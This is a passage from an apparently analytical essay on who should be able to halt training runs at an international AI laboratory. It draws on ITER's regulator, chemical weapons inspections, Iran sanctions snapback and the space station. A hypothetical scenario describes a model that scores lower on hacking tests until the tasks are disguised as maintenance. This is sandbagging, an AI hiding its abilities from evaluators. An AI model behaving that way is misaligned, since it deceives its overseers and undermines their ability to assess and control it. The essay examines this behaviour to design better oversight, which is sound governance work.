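ITER's managers expected a short delay. Perrier wrote in February that the decision had not affected the schedule so far and that ITER would answer the main questions in the second quarter. Alain Bécoulet, the head of engineering, told Physics Today that he expected approval by early autumn and assembly to resume in November. He said the concern about shielding arose because ITER had supplied too much detail about a design that was still changing. In May ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit, a step it could reverse.

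In late 2022 ITER found corrosion in the cooling pipes of its thermal shields, which protect the magnets from heat. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quoted Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's new director-general, as saying there was no choice but to take out the section already installed. If ASN, the French nuclear regulator, had approved the welding on schedule, engineers might have had to separate two sections instead of lifting out one. ASN had refused because of other concerns and did not know about the corrosion, so this was partly luck, but the refusal gave ITER time to find the problem before welding.

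In its report for 2022, ASN also criticised a lack of safety culture in the way ITER had handled the misshapen sections. The repairs and a redesign then took years. ITER's 2024 schedule postponed the start of experiments from 2025 to 2034, but the regulator's share of that delay is difficult to isolate because the pandemic had already slowed deliveries and ITER would have had to repair the defects in any case.

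The hold point has lasted longer than all the early forecasts. According to ASNR's report on 2025, ITER still needed authorisation to begin assembling the vessel and planned to apply in 2026. Meanwhile, it has kept placing repaired sections in the pit. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reported that seven of the nine were in position by 26 November 2026 and that the last two should follow by mid-2027. This saves time if the regulator approves the assembly. If the regulator finds another serious fault, ITER may have to lift out several sections, each weighing about 1,400 tonnes with the lifting gear, and the regulator will know how much a refusal would cost.

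### Whether anyone called it political

The regulator, ITER and Physics Today all described the dispute in technical terms, and none of them reported that a member had accused France of political motives. Either the timing of the stop or the origin of the parts could have raised that suspicion. The stop came a month before Russia, an ITER member, invaded Ukraine and became an adversary of the French government, and the misshapen sections came from South Korea.

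France had little reason to want a delay. The EU pays about 45 per cent of ITER's costs, much of the construction work is in France, and a late reactor embarrasses the host country. The regulator had also set the condition in 2013 and listed its objections in detail, and ITER itself had measured the badly fitting sections. Defects later turned up in a section made in Europe too, so the rules did not seem to affect only one member.

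Relations between ITER and the regulator suffered. Barabaschi (2025) counted the "renewal of trust with the regulator" among the reforms that got the project moving again. But this dispute was between an operator and its inspector, which is easier to repair than a dispute between governments.

When a project falls under the host country's law, weaknesses in that law affect every member. ITER planned to line the vessel with beryllium, a metal whose dust can cause an incurable lung disease. Physics Today cited Kathryn Creek, a beryllium specialist, as saying that the French exposure limit was ten times the American and EU limit. Creek had left ITER over what she described as pressure to weaken her advice. Her husband, Robert Winkel, who was ITER's expert on the metal, resigned in March 2022 after managers, he said, had ignored his recommendations. Bécoulet replied that the reactor was designed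 to release nothing. ITER later replaced beryllium with tungsten in its plans, but the issue had not come up through the French regulator's hold point.

### What an AI laboratory could not copy

Doroszczuk could compare ITER's plans with limits that the project had accepted years earlier. Engineers on both sides largely agree on how to calculate a neutron count or the load on a foundation, and on how much is too much. An AI regulator who refused to let a run continue would often rely on a test whose meaning the developers disputed, for example when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. The members would then have to decide whose judgement to trust.

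In the dispute over the LHC, nearly all the qualified physicists agreed that the machine was safe, so judges could treat the opponents' fears as speculative. In AI, prominent researchers and the heads of leading companies warn of catastrophe, so someone suing to stop a run could much more easily show the conceivable link between experiment and harm that the German court required. But if a joint laboratory had CERN's immunities, a court might still dismiss the case. Founders who want outsiders to be able to challenge a run would have to name a tribunal and give it access to the evidence.

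The founders would also have no existing regulator like ASN to rely on. The European Commission's AI Office was created only in 2024 and probably cannot stop a run in progress. Government institutes in the UK and elsewhere test models but cannot stop a developer from training them. A new regulator would have to hire from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies or laboratories it would inspect.

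Slow review is another obstacle. ASN had a year to examine one file, long enough for more than three 100-day training runs. An AI regulator could approve the plan before the run started, agree on the conditions for each later stage, and have its own staff watch the tests. In an immediate danger, the laboratory would still depend on its interlocks and duty officers, as CERN does.

France's lack of a motive to prolong a safety review may be the hardest condition to reproduce for an AI laboratory. A host country with a strong AI company could gain from a long review, even if its inspectors were honest. A treaty could reduce suspicion of the host by giving the power to halt training runs to a panel of regulators from several member states, none of which has a competing company. France and Switzerland already supervise CERN together, although only through requests and certificates.

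ITER's newest safety arrangement suits AI better than its original one. Its managers told the regulator, ASN, that they could not write a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life, because they needed results from the early experiments to justify the later ones. They proposed instead to prove safety one phase at a time. In its report for 2024, ASN found this appropriate for an exploratory project but warned that ITER might complete one phase and then be unable to show that the next was safe. The same could happen to a laboratory that tests its model after each tenth of a run. Its members should agree at the start that they may have to abandon a half-trained model, because by then they will have spent most of the money.

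## When one state objects: chemical weapons inspections, the Iran deal and the space station

The members of CERN and ITER have seldom suspected one another of using safety as a pretext. Rival states have less reason to trust one another, but some have still signed agreements that let one state's objection trigger a response. The ban on chemical weapons, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the International Space Station partnership all do this, though they give the objector very different amounts of power.

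| Arrangement | Who can act alone | What follows | Who can cancel it, and by when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Inspectors visit the suspected site | Three-quarters of the council, within 12 hours | The information behind the suspicion |
| Iran deal, until October 2025 | Any state in the deal | UN sanctions return | The UN Security Council, within 30 days and without a veto | The state's own belief that another had broken the deal |
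| Space station docking, 2019 | Russia's space agency, by objecting | Talks between the partners | The two agencies, by agreement before the docking | A specific technical fault |

### The right to demand an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces it. The OPCW has a staff of inspectors under a director-general, and an Executive Council made up of 41 of the 193 member states. Most of its inspections are routine visits to sites that members have declared. Article IX of the treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control.

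The requesting state sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that it contains the required details, and preparations begin at once. The accused state has no right to refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.

The council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. An honest mistake is not a ground for cancelling. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. This procedure is a reverse vote, in which a request takes effect unless enough members vote it down by a deadline.

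An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31, vote to cancel it. The state requesting the inspection therefore needs only nine to eleven members that don't vote to cancel, depending on whether the two states in the dispute sit on the council. Those members don't have to attend, because the threshold is based on all 41 members rather than those present. If an inspection needed the two-thirds majority required for the council's other decisions of substance, the requesting state would have to find 28 supporters.

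Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a scenario that experts from eight countries worked through at a workshop in Washington. The US suspects an invented country of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex. Its evidence is an American paediatrician's conversation with a worker there, an intercepted phone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. The request for an inspection reaches The Hague at 7.45 in the morning, so the council has until 7.45 in the evening to block it. The council meets at one o'clock, and the opponents don't have enough votes. Travel takes longer than the decision, because the staff estimate that they need 30 inspectors and the two airlines that fly there can each take only ten a day.

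The accused state has some protection once the inspectors arrive. It can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can refuse to admit an observer from the accusing state, although the final report will record the refusal. Under the treaty's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, only specially designated inspectors may take part, and the accused state has up to 108 hours after the team lands before it must let them into the site. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Afterwards the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the cost.

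A joint AI laboratory would have similar secrets to protect. British officials who ran practice inspections at their own government's sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access if staff prepared them carefully. An AI model may be easier to shield than a weapons factory, because testers can query it without seeing its parameters or learning how its developers trained it.

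### Why nobody has asked for one

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. No state appears to have requested one since.

Governments have suspected violations. By 2002 the US had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the US over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused would soon demand an inspection of one of the accuser's own sites to deter governments from requesting inspections. The accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an informant such as the worker in the workshop's scenario.

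Syria gave members a much stronger reason to use the procedure. It joined the treaty in 2013 after a nerve agent attack on the suburbs of Damascus, and reports of further attacks began the next year. Trapp explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that members were reluctant to use the procedure partly because nobody had ever tried it. They seem to have feared the political risks, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. The director-general instead negotiated fact-finding missions with the Syrian government. Their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left the missions open to accusations of bias.

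Members had an easier way to get an inspection in Syria. In 2013 the council instructed the staff to inspect any site that a member linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the director-general considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council could not stop such an inspection. Trapp notes that no member used this power either, so fear of losing a vote was probably not what deterred them.

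The US, the UK and France launched airstrikes on Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

Brazil, India, the US and several other countries have held trial inspections, and the OPCW trains inspectors for real ones every year, but governments are still reluctant to use the procedure. Similarly, the drills Miotti and Wasil propose for an AI kill switch would keep an emergency procedure in working order but might not make a government willing to use it. The preparations for inspections are also incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its teams should enter their territory.

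The unused right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, since a government considering a secret factory can't be sure that nobody will ask to see it. Nobody can measure that effect. The right did not protect people in Syria, where a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed government forces for several chemical attacks carried out after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

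### Sudan and the milder procedure

The latest test of chemical weapons inspections has been in Sudan. In 2025 the US accused the Sudanese government of using chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denies the accusation. According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but not enough to prove that weapons had caused it. The Washington Post published documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions.

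Members have so far used a gentler procedure in Article IX, a request for clarification. The council passes the question on within 24 hours, and the accused state has ten days to answer. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request from France and other members, dated 5 March. This is probably the request about Sudan that the OPCW later confirmed to The National (2026). In September the OPCW said the process was still going on, and the council was still examining the allegations at the end of November. If the March request was the one about Sudan, the process had by then lasted almost nine months, despite the ten-day deadline for an answer.

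Sudan's own investigation is the only one inside the country that has reported to the OPCW. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a Sudanese committee told the OPCW in July that it had found no evidence at the places it examined. The American ambassador demanded "unhindered, transparent access" for OPCW staff. Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to check the claims and had received no answer.

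A challenge inspection would oblige Sudan to give that access, and the council seems unlikely to cancel it. Both countries are on the council, Sudan until May 2027, but neither could vote on the inspection, and opponents would need 31 of the other 39 members to cancel it. The council reserves ten seats for a group of Western states that includes the US. If the other nine did not vote to cancel, opponents would have at most 30 votes and the inspection would go ahead.

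OPCW (2025) told its council in October that its staff could not open an investigation themselves and that only member states could take decisive action. The same month, Human Rights Watch (2025) urged all members to support an investigation, including by a challenge inspection, and called on the US to publish the evidence behind its sanctions. The US has not explained why it hasn't requested a challenge inspection. It may want to protect its sources, which would fit Tucker's account, but reluctance to send inspectors into a civil war would also be reason enough not to ask.

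This record gives little reason to fear that members would flood a joint laboratory with frivolous alarms, though a member that wanted to slow the others down would gain more from a halt than an accuser gains from a challenge inspection. A suspected factory can keep working while the inspectors look round, whereas halting a training run would cost the other owners perhaps $10 million a day. The record gives more reason to worry that members would fail to call for a halt when one was needed. A government that learned of a danger through its spies might say nothing if the charter made it explain to every rival how it knew. The laboratory could let members report such a warning in confidence to the safety board, whose experts could then look for the same danger in their own tests.

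### Snapback in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK and the US to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council promised to lift its sanctions in return. The Western states wanted a way to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated. New sanctions would normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, two of which, Russia and China, might protect Iran. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the vote, in a procedure that soon became known as snapback:

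1. A state in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT at the end of the thirtieth day.

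Resolution 2231 let an accusing state with a permanent seat on the Council decide the result. Britain could notify the Council and then veto the resolution that would have kept the sanctions relief in place, so nobody could cancel the procedure without its consent. Germany could also notify the Council but had no veto, so it would have depended on an ally to block the resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bars the accuser from voting.

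The accusing state also did not have to convince anyone of the facts. Under the nuclear deal, a joint commission and then foreign ministers would discuss a complaint, but no court or panel could rule on whether a breach was serious enough.

The US was the first to try snapback, notifying the Council in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected that argument, including Britain, France and Germany, and the Council's presidents declined to start the procedure. When Washington announced after 30 days that the sanctions were back, almost everyone ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in early 2021.

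Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. That June, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, although the deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The three governments had offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the US, let nuclear inspectors back in and accounted for its stockpile, but they were not satisfied with Iran's response. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed with four votes in favour, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed with four. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

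The deadline probably mattered as much as the evidence. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the right to trigger snapback. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but a European government that waited another seven weeks would have permanently lost its strongest means of pressure. The holder of an expiring right has a reason to use it at the last moment, whether or not the danger has changed. If an AI laboratory's charter gave members a temporary right to halt runs, for instance until permanent arrangements took effect, the laboratory could expect a crisis shortly before that right expired.

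### Whether the Europeans had the right

Russia, China and Iran argued that the three governments had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own promises under it. Europe had kept some sanctions on Iran that it should have lifted in October 2023. Iran also argued that the US had wrecked the deal by leaving it and that Iran's own breaches were a lawful response. Many governments saw demands for better Iranian cooperation as one-sided because Israel and the US had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

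The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, had never left the deal, and had negotiated for years while Iran's stockpile grew. Their claim was much stronger than the American one in 2020 because they were clearly still participants. The charge that they had also broken the deal is harder to dismiss. Resolution 2231 didn't require the accuser to have kept its own promises, but a state that has broken an agreement is in a weak position to enforce it.

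Since no tribunal could settle the argument, the outcome depended on what other governments accepted. In 2020 nearly all the Council's members treated the notification as void, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. In 2025 nine of the 15 voted against keeping the sanctions lifted, and the UN restored them. The designers of snapback wanted a procedure that needed no majority, but it worked only when most of the Council agreed that the state starting it was entitled to do so. The founders of a joint laboratory should say in advance whether a member that has stopped paying, or has given notice to leave, keeps its right to halt a run. They should also name an official who decides whether a notice to halt is valid.

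Opponents of snapback could still hinder its enforcement. The return of the old sanctions revived a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to watch for violations, but both needed new decisions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel but that they were never approved. Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (10 September 2026) reports resistance to reviving the committee too. A week later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although it had won 11 votes.

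Russia's ambassador repeated that the snapback had been illegal. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the Russian delegation also argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, leaving no legal basis for the meeting. The American deputy ambassador accused Russia and China of hiding forbidden dealings with Iran. France's ambassador said that his government would study how to ensure the sanctions are enforced. According to the Associated Press, one possibility is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, the UK and the US, like the one formed for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024.

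The sanctions did not bring Iran back to its obligations either. A year after they returned, UN inspectors still couldn't verify the stockpile, although the bombing and a later war make it impossible to say what the sanctions would have achieved alone. Halting an AI run is simpler, because it is clear whether the machines have stopped. But keeping a run stopped also takes people to guard the saved states and check that nobody trains elsewhere. If the council has to approve their budget or appointments by consensus, one member could block approval and leave the halt formally in force with no means to enforce it.

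### Russia's objection to Crew Dragon

The US, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run the International Space Station under agreements that call for consensus on most shared decisions. The station has no reverse vote and no single-member veto written for emergencies. NASA, the American space agency, is responsible for the station's overall safety rules, but in practice it can't easily ignore the Russian agency, Roscosmos, because the station relies on Russian engines to hold its orbit and Russian cosmonauts live on board.

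On 22 February 2019 NASA and SpaceX finished their main review before the first test flight of Crew Dragon, a capsule that would later carry astronauts. The test was an uncrewed flight to the space station. Roscosmos raised one objection, about what would happen if the capsule's computers failed during the final approach. Russian spacecraft have a separate backup system that can steer them away from the station. Crew Dragon instead relied on several computers that checked one another, which NASA considered safe enough.

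The agencies settled the matter within days, before the launch on 2 March. They agreed on extra precautions, such as closing hatches inside the station and keeping the crew's route to their Soyuz return capsule clear. Crew Dragon docked safely on 3 March, and SpaceX didn't have to redesign it.

Russia had a financial motive to object. Since the US retired its space shuttles in 2011, every astronaut had travelled to the station in a Soyuz, and NASA was paying Russia more than $80 million a seat. Crew Dragon would end that monopoly. But a week's delay would have done little to protect that income, and Roscosmos accepted a remedy that did not delay the flight. Its concern was also easy to believe, because three people were on board the station, two of them from partner countries.

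NASA didn't have to judge Russia's motives, because Roscosmos had named a particular failure and the partners could reduce the harm it might do. A joint laboratory could likewise require any member that objects to a training run to state which event it fears and what precaution would satisfy it, perhaps cutting the model's internet access or adding a second monitor. A member that only wanted delay would find it harder to reject a precaution it had suggested. The rule would fail for a government that is worried but can't say precisely why, and nobody yet understands AI models as well as engineers understand a docking.

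### The hole in the Soyuz

A safety dispute six months earlier had gone much worse. On 30 August 2018 the station's crew traced a slow loss of air pressure to a hole about two millimetres wide in a docked Soyuz capsule, and sealed it with epoxy. Roscosmos first suspected a meteorite. Within days its head, Dmitry Rogozin, said someone had drilled the hole, and that his investigators would consider whether it had happened on the ground or in space.

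Russian newspapers then reported a theory that American astronauts had drilled the hole to force an early return to Earth. The station's American commander denied that the crew was involved. On 13 September Rogozin and the head of NASA issued a joint statement asking people not to speculate until the investigation was over. In December two cosmonauts cut into the capsule's insulation during a spacewalk to collect samples from around the hole. The damaged section burned up later that month, as that part of a Soyuz always does during reentry.

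Roscosmos never published its findings. Rogozin said in 2019 that the agency knew what had happened but would not tell the public. In August 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS quoted an unnamed official who blamed an American astronaut. NASA rejected the accusation and defended her. The TASS article appeared two weeks after a newly arrived Russian module fired its thrusters by mistake and turned the station out of position, which drew much foreign criticism of Russian engineering.

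The timing, the anonymous source and the withheld report all suggest that the accusation served to deflect blame. The hole seems more likely to have come from a mistake at the Russian factory, which a worker hid with a patch that later failed. Nobody outside Roscosmos can confirm this, because the agency built the capsule, investigated the hole, held the samples and decided what to release.

The partnership's rules did not let Russia halt work on the station over this claim, and work continued throughout. In an AI laboratory a similar claim could do more harm. Suppose a model's safeguards failed at a data centre in one member state, and that state blamed an engineer seconded from a rival member. It could then demand that training stop until the rival withdrew its staff. The other members could check the accusation only with the access logs and saved states from the time of the failure, so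 the laboratory should copy both automatically to a site that the host state doesn't control.

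## The options tried on the same emergency

Members of a joint AI laboratory could have motives as mixed as Russia's were over Crew Dragon. Applying each halt rule to the same invented emergency makes the rules easier to compare.

### A bad result at two in the morning

Nine states run a laboratory, each with one vote and an equal share of the cost. The laboratory is on day 50 of a 100-day training run that costs $10 million a day. The model is in reinforcement learning and already writes and runs code. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, automatic tests on the latest saved state show that the model's score on hacking tasks has halved since day 42, although its ordinary programming has kept improving. When an engineer disguises the same tasks as routine maintenance, the score goes back up.

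The model may be hiding what it can do, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls sandbagging. But a bug in the test software could produce the same pattern. The staff need three days to check the software and about two weeks to test the model properly.

By 7 a.m. the member governments have heard the news, and one asks for a halt. Its own companies are about six months behind the joint laboratory and would welcome a delay. Its experts also seem sincerely worried.

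| Who can halt the run | First hour | First day | First month | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The duty officer stops it | A senior manager extends the halt or lets it lapse | The case passes to the safety board | The manager, later the board |
| Director | Stops it or waits for more tests | Can still do either | Explains the delay to the council | The director |
| Safety board | Can't meet in time | Meets by video | Examines a safety case | Four of its five members |
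| Council vote | Can't meet in time | Delegates await instructions | Votes while the run continues | Five of the nine members |
| Any one member | Hasn't heard yet | Stops it | Keeps it stopped | The member that stopped it |
| Reverse vote | Nobody has asked yet | It stops on request, and the others have 12 hours to cancel | The halt lasts until a fixed end date | Seven of the other eight members, by the deadline |

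Only people in the building can act in the first hour. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, the halt lapses unless a senior manager supports it, and the evidence is ambiguous enough that a tired manager could refuse in good faith. OpenAI's rule would work better in this case because staff would have to show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, which they couldn't do. However, OpenAI wrote that rule for breaches of security boundaries, so a strange test score might not trigger it.

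Before the safety board restarted the run, the staff would have to show that the model wasn't hiding anything, using tests that it might have learned to recognise. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that clear evidence that reliable testing won't arrive in time is reason enough to pause. The staff could also go back to the saved state from day 42 and change the training that followed. That would throw away eight days of work, worth $80 million, and the model might already have been hiding something by then.

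Training continues while a council waits to vote on a halt. If the delegates take five days to get instructions, no one can stop the run until day 55. Under the weighted votes in Forethought's plan, the US could order a halt on Saturday morning, but a worried Dutch government could only try to persuade Washington to do so.

If any one member can stop the run, the worried government does so immediately and nobody can overrule it. The halt lasts until that government is satisfied or has obtained whatever else it wants.

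With a reverse vote modelled on the ban on chemical weapons, the halt begins when the request arrives at 7 a.m. Cancelling it takes three-quarters of the nine members, so seven of the other eight must vote to cancel by 7 p.m. A government that nobody can reach on a Saturday in effect supports the halt. If each of the eight had a one in ten chance of missing the deadline, a baseless halt would survive for that reason alone 19 per cent of the time. The laboratory would need ministers on call at weekends. The halt would also need an end date, because it could otherwise go on indefinitely, whereas a chemical weapons inspection ends after 84 hours.

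### How often each rule goes wrong

The following calculations are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often governments misjudge a test result.

Suppose that the alarm is false and that each member has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly wanting a halt, independently of the others. The chance that all nine judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself nine times, or 63 per cent. If any one member can halt the run, the chance of a false halt is whatever remains:

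1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

Here p is each member's chance of error and n is the number of members. Under majority rule, at least five members have to make the same mistake, which happens in about 0.003 per cent of false alarms, or one in 30,000.

Now suppose the danger is real and each member has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it. If any one member can halt the run, the laboratory misses the danger only when all nine fail to recognise it, which has a probability of 0.4⁹, or 0.03 per cent. Under a majority vote, the laboratory misses the danger whenever four or fewer members recognise it, which happens 27 per cent of the time.

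The same method works for the other rules. The last column assumes that one member wants a halt at every alarm, whatever the evidence.

| Who must want the halt for it to last | False halt | Missed halt | False halt with one member that always wants one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine members | 37% | 0.03% | 100% |
| Any two members | 7% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Any three members (reverse vote) | 0.8% | 2.5% | 6% |
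| Five members (majority) | 0.003% | 27% | 0.04% |
| Six members (two-thirds) | 0.0001% | 52% | 0.002% |
| All nine (any one can cancel a halt) | almost never | 99% | almost never |
| Two of the five people on a safety board | 2% | 9% | 19% |
| One decision-maker | 5% | 40% | 100% if it is that member, otherwise 5% |

The reverse vote corresponds to three members because the member that asks for a halt needs at least two others not to vote for cancelling it. The safety board's row is calculated as if its members judged as well as governments do and a restart took four votes. In practice, board members would see more of the evidence than governments and should judge better. The last row covers a director who decides alone and the US under Forethought's voting rules. A single decision-maker misses more dangers than a majority of nine equal members.

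The best rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is genuine, that a false halt lasts two weeks and costs $140 million, and that a missed danger costs $10 billion. The average cost of mistakes per alarm is then about $49 million if one member can sustain a halt, $11 million if it takes two, $14 million if it takes three, and $133 million if it takes a majority.

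This ranking changes with the size of the disaster. If a missed danger cost $1 billion, the laboratory would do best to require three members to halt the run. If it cost $1 trillion, the laboratory would do best to let any one member halt the run, even though more than a third of false alarms would then cause a halt.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest members can still produce too many halts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard explanation. In its model, several agents want what is best for everyone, and each can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is harmful, the agent who most overestimates its value decides for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder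 who most overestimated the prize.

The chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action grows quickly with the number of agents. In the paper's example, the harm equals the typical size of an agent's error. With four agents, there is about an even chance that at least one goes ahead. By the same formula, the chance with nine agents is 79 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues include cases where one agent can block the others, such as a veto in the UN Security Council. The rule that lets any one member halt a run therefore gives too much weight to the most frightened government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets any council member cancel an emergency halt, which gives too much weight to the least frightened government, so its row in the table shows 99 per cent of real dangers missed.

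A party acting alone is probably less of a problem when others can undo the action, which favours short pauses over deleting saved states. Even then, parties who disagree could waste resources undoing each other's decisions, for example if one government kept halting a run that the director kept restarting.

One proposed remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Another is for each party to give its own judgement less weight. A government about to halt the run alone should ask what it would believe if it knew that eight equally well-informed governments had looked at the same results and seen no reason to stop. This advice doesn't fit a government that knows something the others don't, for instance from its spies.

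Their third remedy is to defer to the group. In a simulation with five agents, majority voting did almost as well as perfect knowledge. But missed dangers and false alarms count equally in the simulation, whereas in an AI laboratory a missed danger may do far more harm, so the result is weak support for deciding halts by majority.

A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that people acting alone have often done good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They answer that other pressures may have suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right level. They also accept that urging conformity does harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone.

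Members of a joint laboratory may well stay silent about dangers they recognise. Workers on oil rigs often let unsafe acts pass, and no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. If half of the members that recognise a danger said nothing, a majority vote that needs five votes would miss 90 per cent of real dangers, while a rule that lets any one member halt the run would miss 4 per cent.

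A reverse vote would miss such an emergency about 6 per cent of the time. One government still has to ask for the halt, but worried governments that prefer to keep quiet can help by not voting to cancel it. The strongest argument for a reverse vote is that only one government has to take the diplomatic risk.

### Members that don't judge independently

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the members' mistakes are independent and each member is trying to judge the danger. The trailing government in the scenario may instead be trying to delay the laboratory, in which case its chance of asking for a halt depends on what it would gain. If it asks at every alarm, the rule that lets any one member halt the run turns every false alarm into a halt, as the last column of the table shows.

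A strategic member also changes which threshold is best. With the same assumed costs, the average cost of mistakes rises to about $45 million per alarm if two members can sustain a halt, but stays near $12 million if it takes three, because the strategic member then needs two honest but mistaken partners instead of one. If it has one reliable ally, 30 per cent of false alarms become halts under a reverse vote. If it has two reliable allies, it can halt the run whenever it likes.

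Voting blocs cause a similar problem. If each of Forethought's nine founders had one vote and the five in the Five Eyes always voted together, those five would be a majority. The nine governments would in effect make one judgement, and would miss 40 per cent of real dangers instead of 27 per cent.

Honest, unallied governments can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. This matters especially when the model may be hiding its abilities. Suppose one real danger in ten leaves no trace in the results members see. The rule that lets any one member halt the run would then miss about 10 per cent of dangers instead of 0.03 per cent, and adding members would not help. An outside evaluator running different tests would help more.

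The remedies for the unilateralist's curse are meant for agents who care about the common good, so a strategic member has no reason to follow them. Such a member might even call for more discussion to delay the decision. Sharing the evidence still helps, because the other members can then judge the warning without guessing the motive behind it.

### Halts that expire

A laboratory could limit the damage by making every halt temporary. If each member could stop the run alone for three days, twice a year, nine members could stop work for up to 54 days a year, worth $540 million. If all the halts fell within one run, it would take 154 days instead of 100.

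The members would probably not use the whole allowance. If the laboratory had 12 false alarms a year and members judged them honestly, the 37 per cent error rate would lead to four or five false halts, wasting about 13 days and $133 million. Under a reverse vote, most of those halts would end within 12 hours and waste about two days in all.

A single strategic member could halt the run for six days a year. That might be enough to delay a release past a rival's launch, but it would not let a company that is six months behind catch up. The lost computing would cost $60 million, of which the member would pay less than $7 million.

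A time limit also hurts members with a genuine concern. In the scenario, three days are enough to check the test software but not to test the model properly, so the halt would expire just as the staff had ruled out a software fault. The worried government would have to find allies by then, or use its second halt and have none left for the rest of the year.

Halts based on the same evidence should therefore run at the same time. Nine worried members would then stop training for three days instead of 27, and a further halt would need new evidence or the support of other members. A shared yearly allowance would be worse, because a strategic member could use it up in January and leave the laboratory without protection.

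### When a strategic halt pays

A strategic halt benefits the caller if its companies gain more from the delay than it loses. If the members share losses equally, each bears $1.1 million of the laboratory's $10 million daily loss. A two-week halt would cost the trailing government about $16 million and its eight partners $124 million. The government would also get the finished model two weeks later, which matters more to a state whose hospitals and ministries plan to use it.

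A member gains most from a halt when it has a rival programme outside the laboratory that is only weeks behind. During the halt, the trailing company could win some customers who would not wait for the joint model. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look careful about safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable product. A government whose companies are slightly ahead of the laboratory also has a motive to halt the run, because a halt protects their lead.

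Most of this gain disappears if work outside the project stops too. The trailing government would still pay its share of the idle computing, and its own companies would lose the same two weeks. Forethought's proposed ban on outside training would have this effect, except where the project approved a run by a national company.

A ban on outside work wouldn't stop a government from threatening a halt to win concessions on other matters. This threat is strong if the government can halt the run indefinitely, and much weaker if the halt lapses after three days or needs two other supporters.

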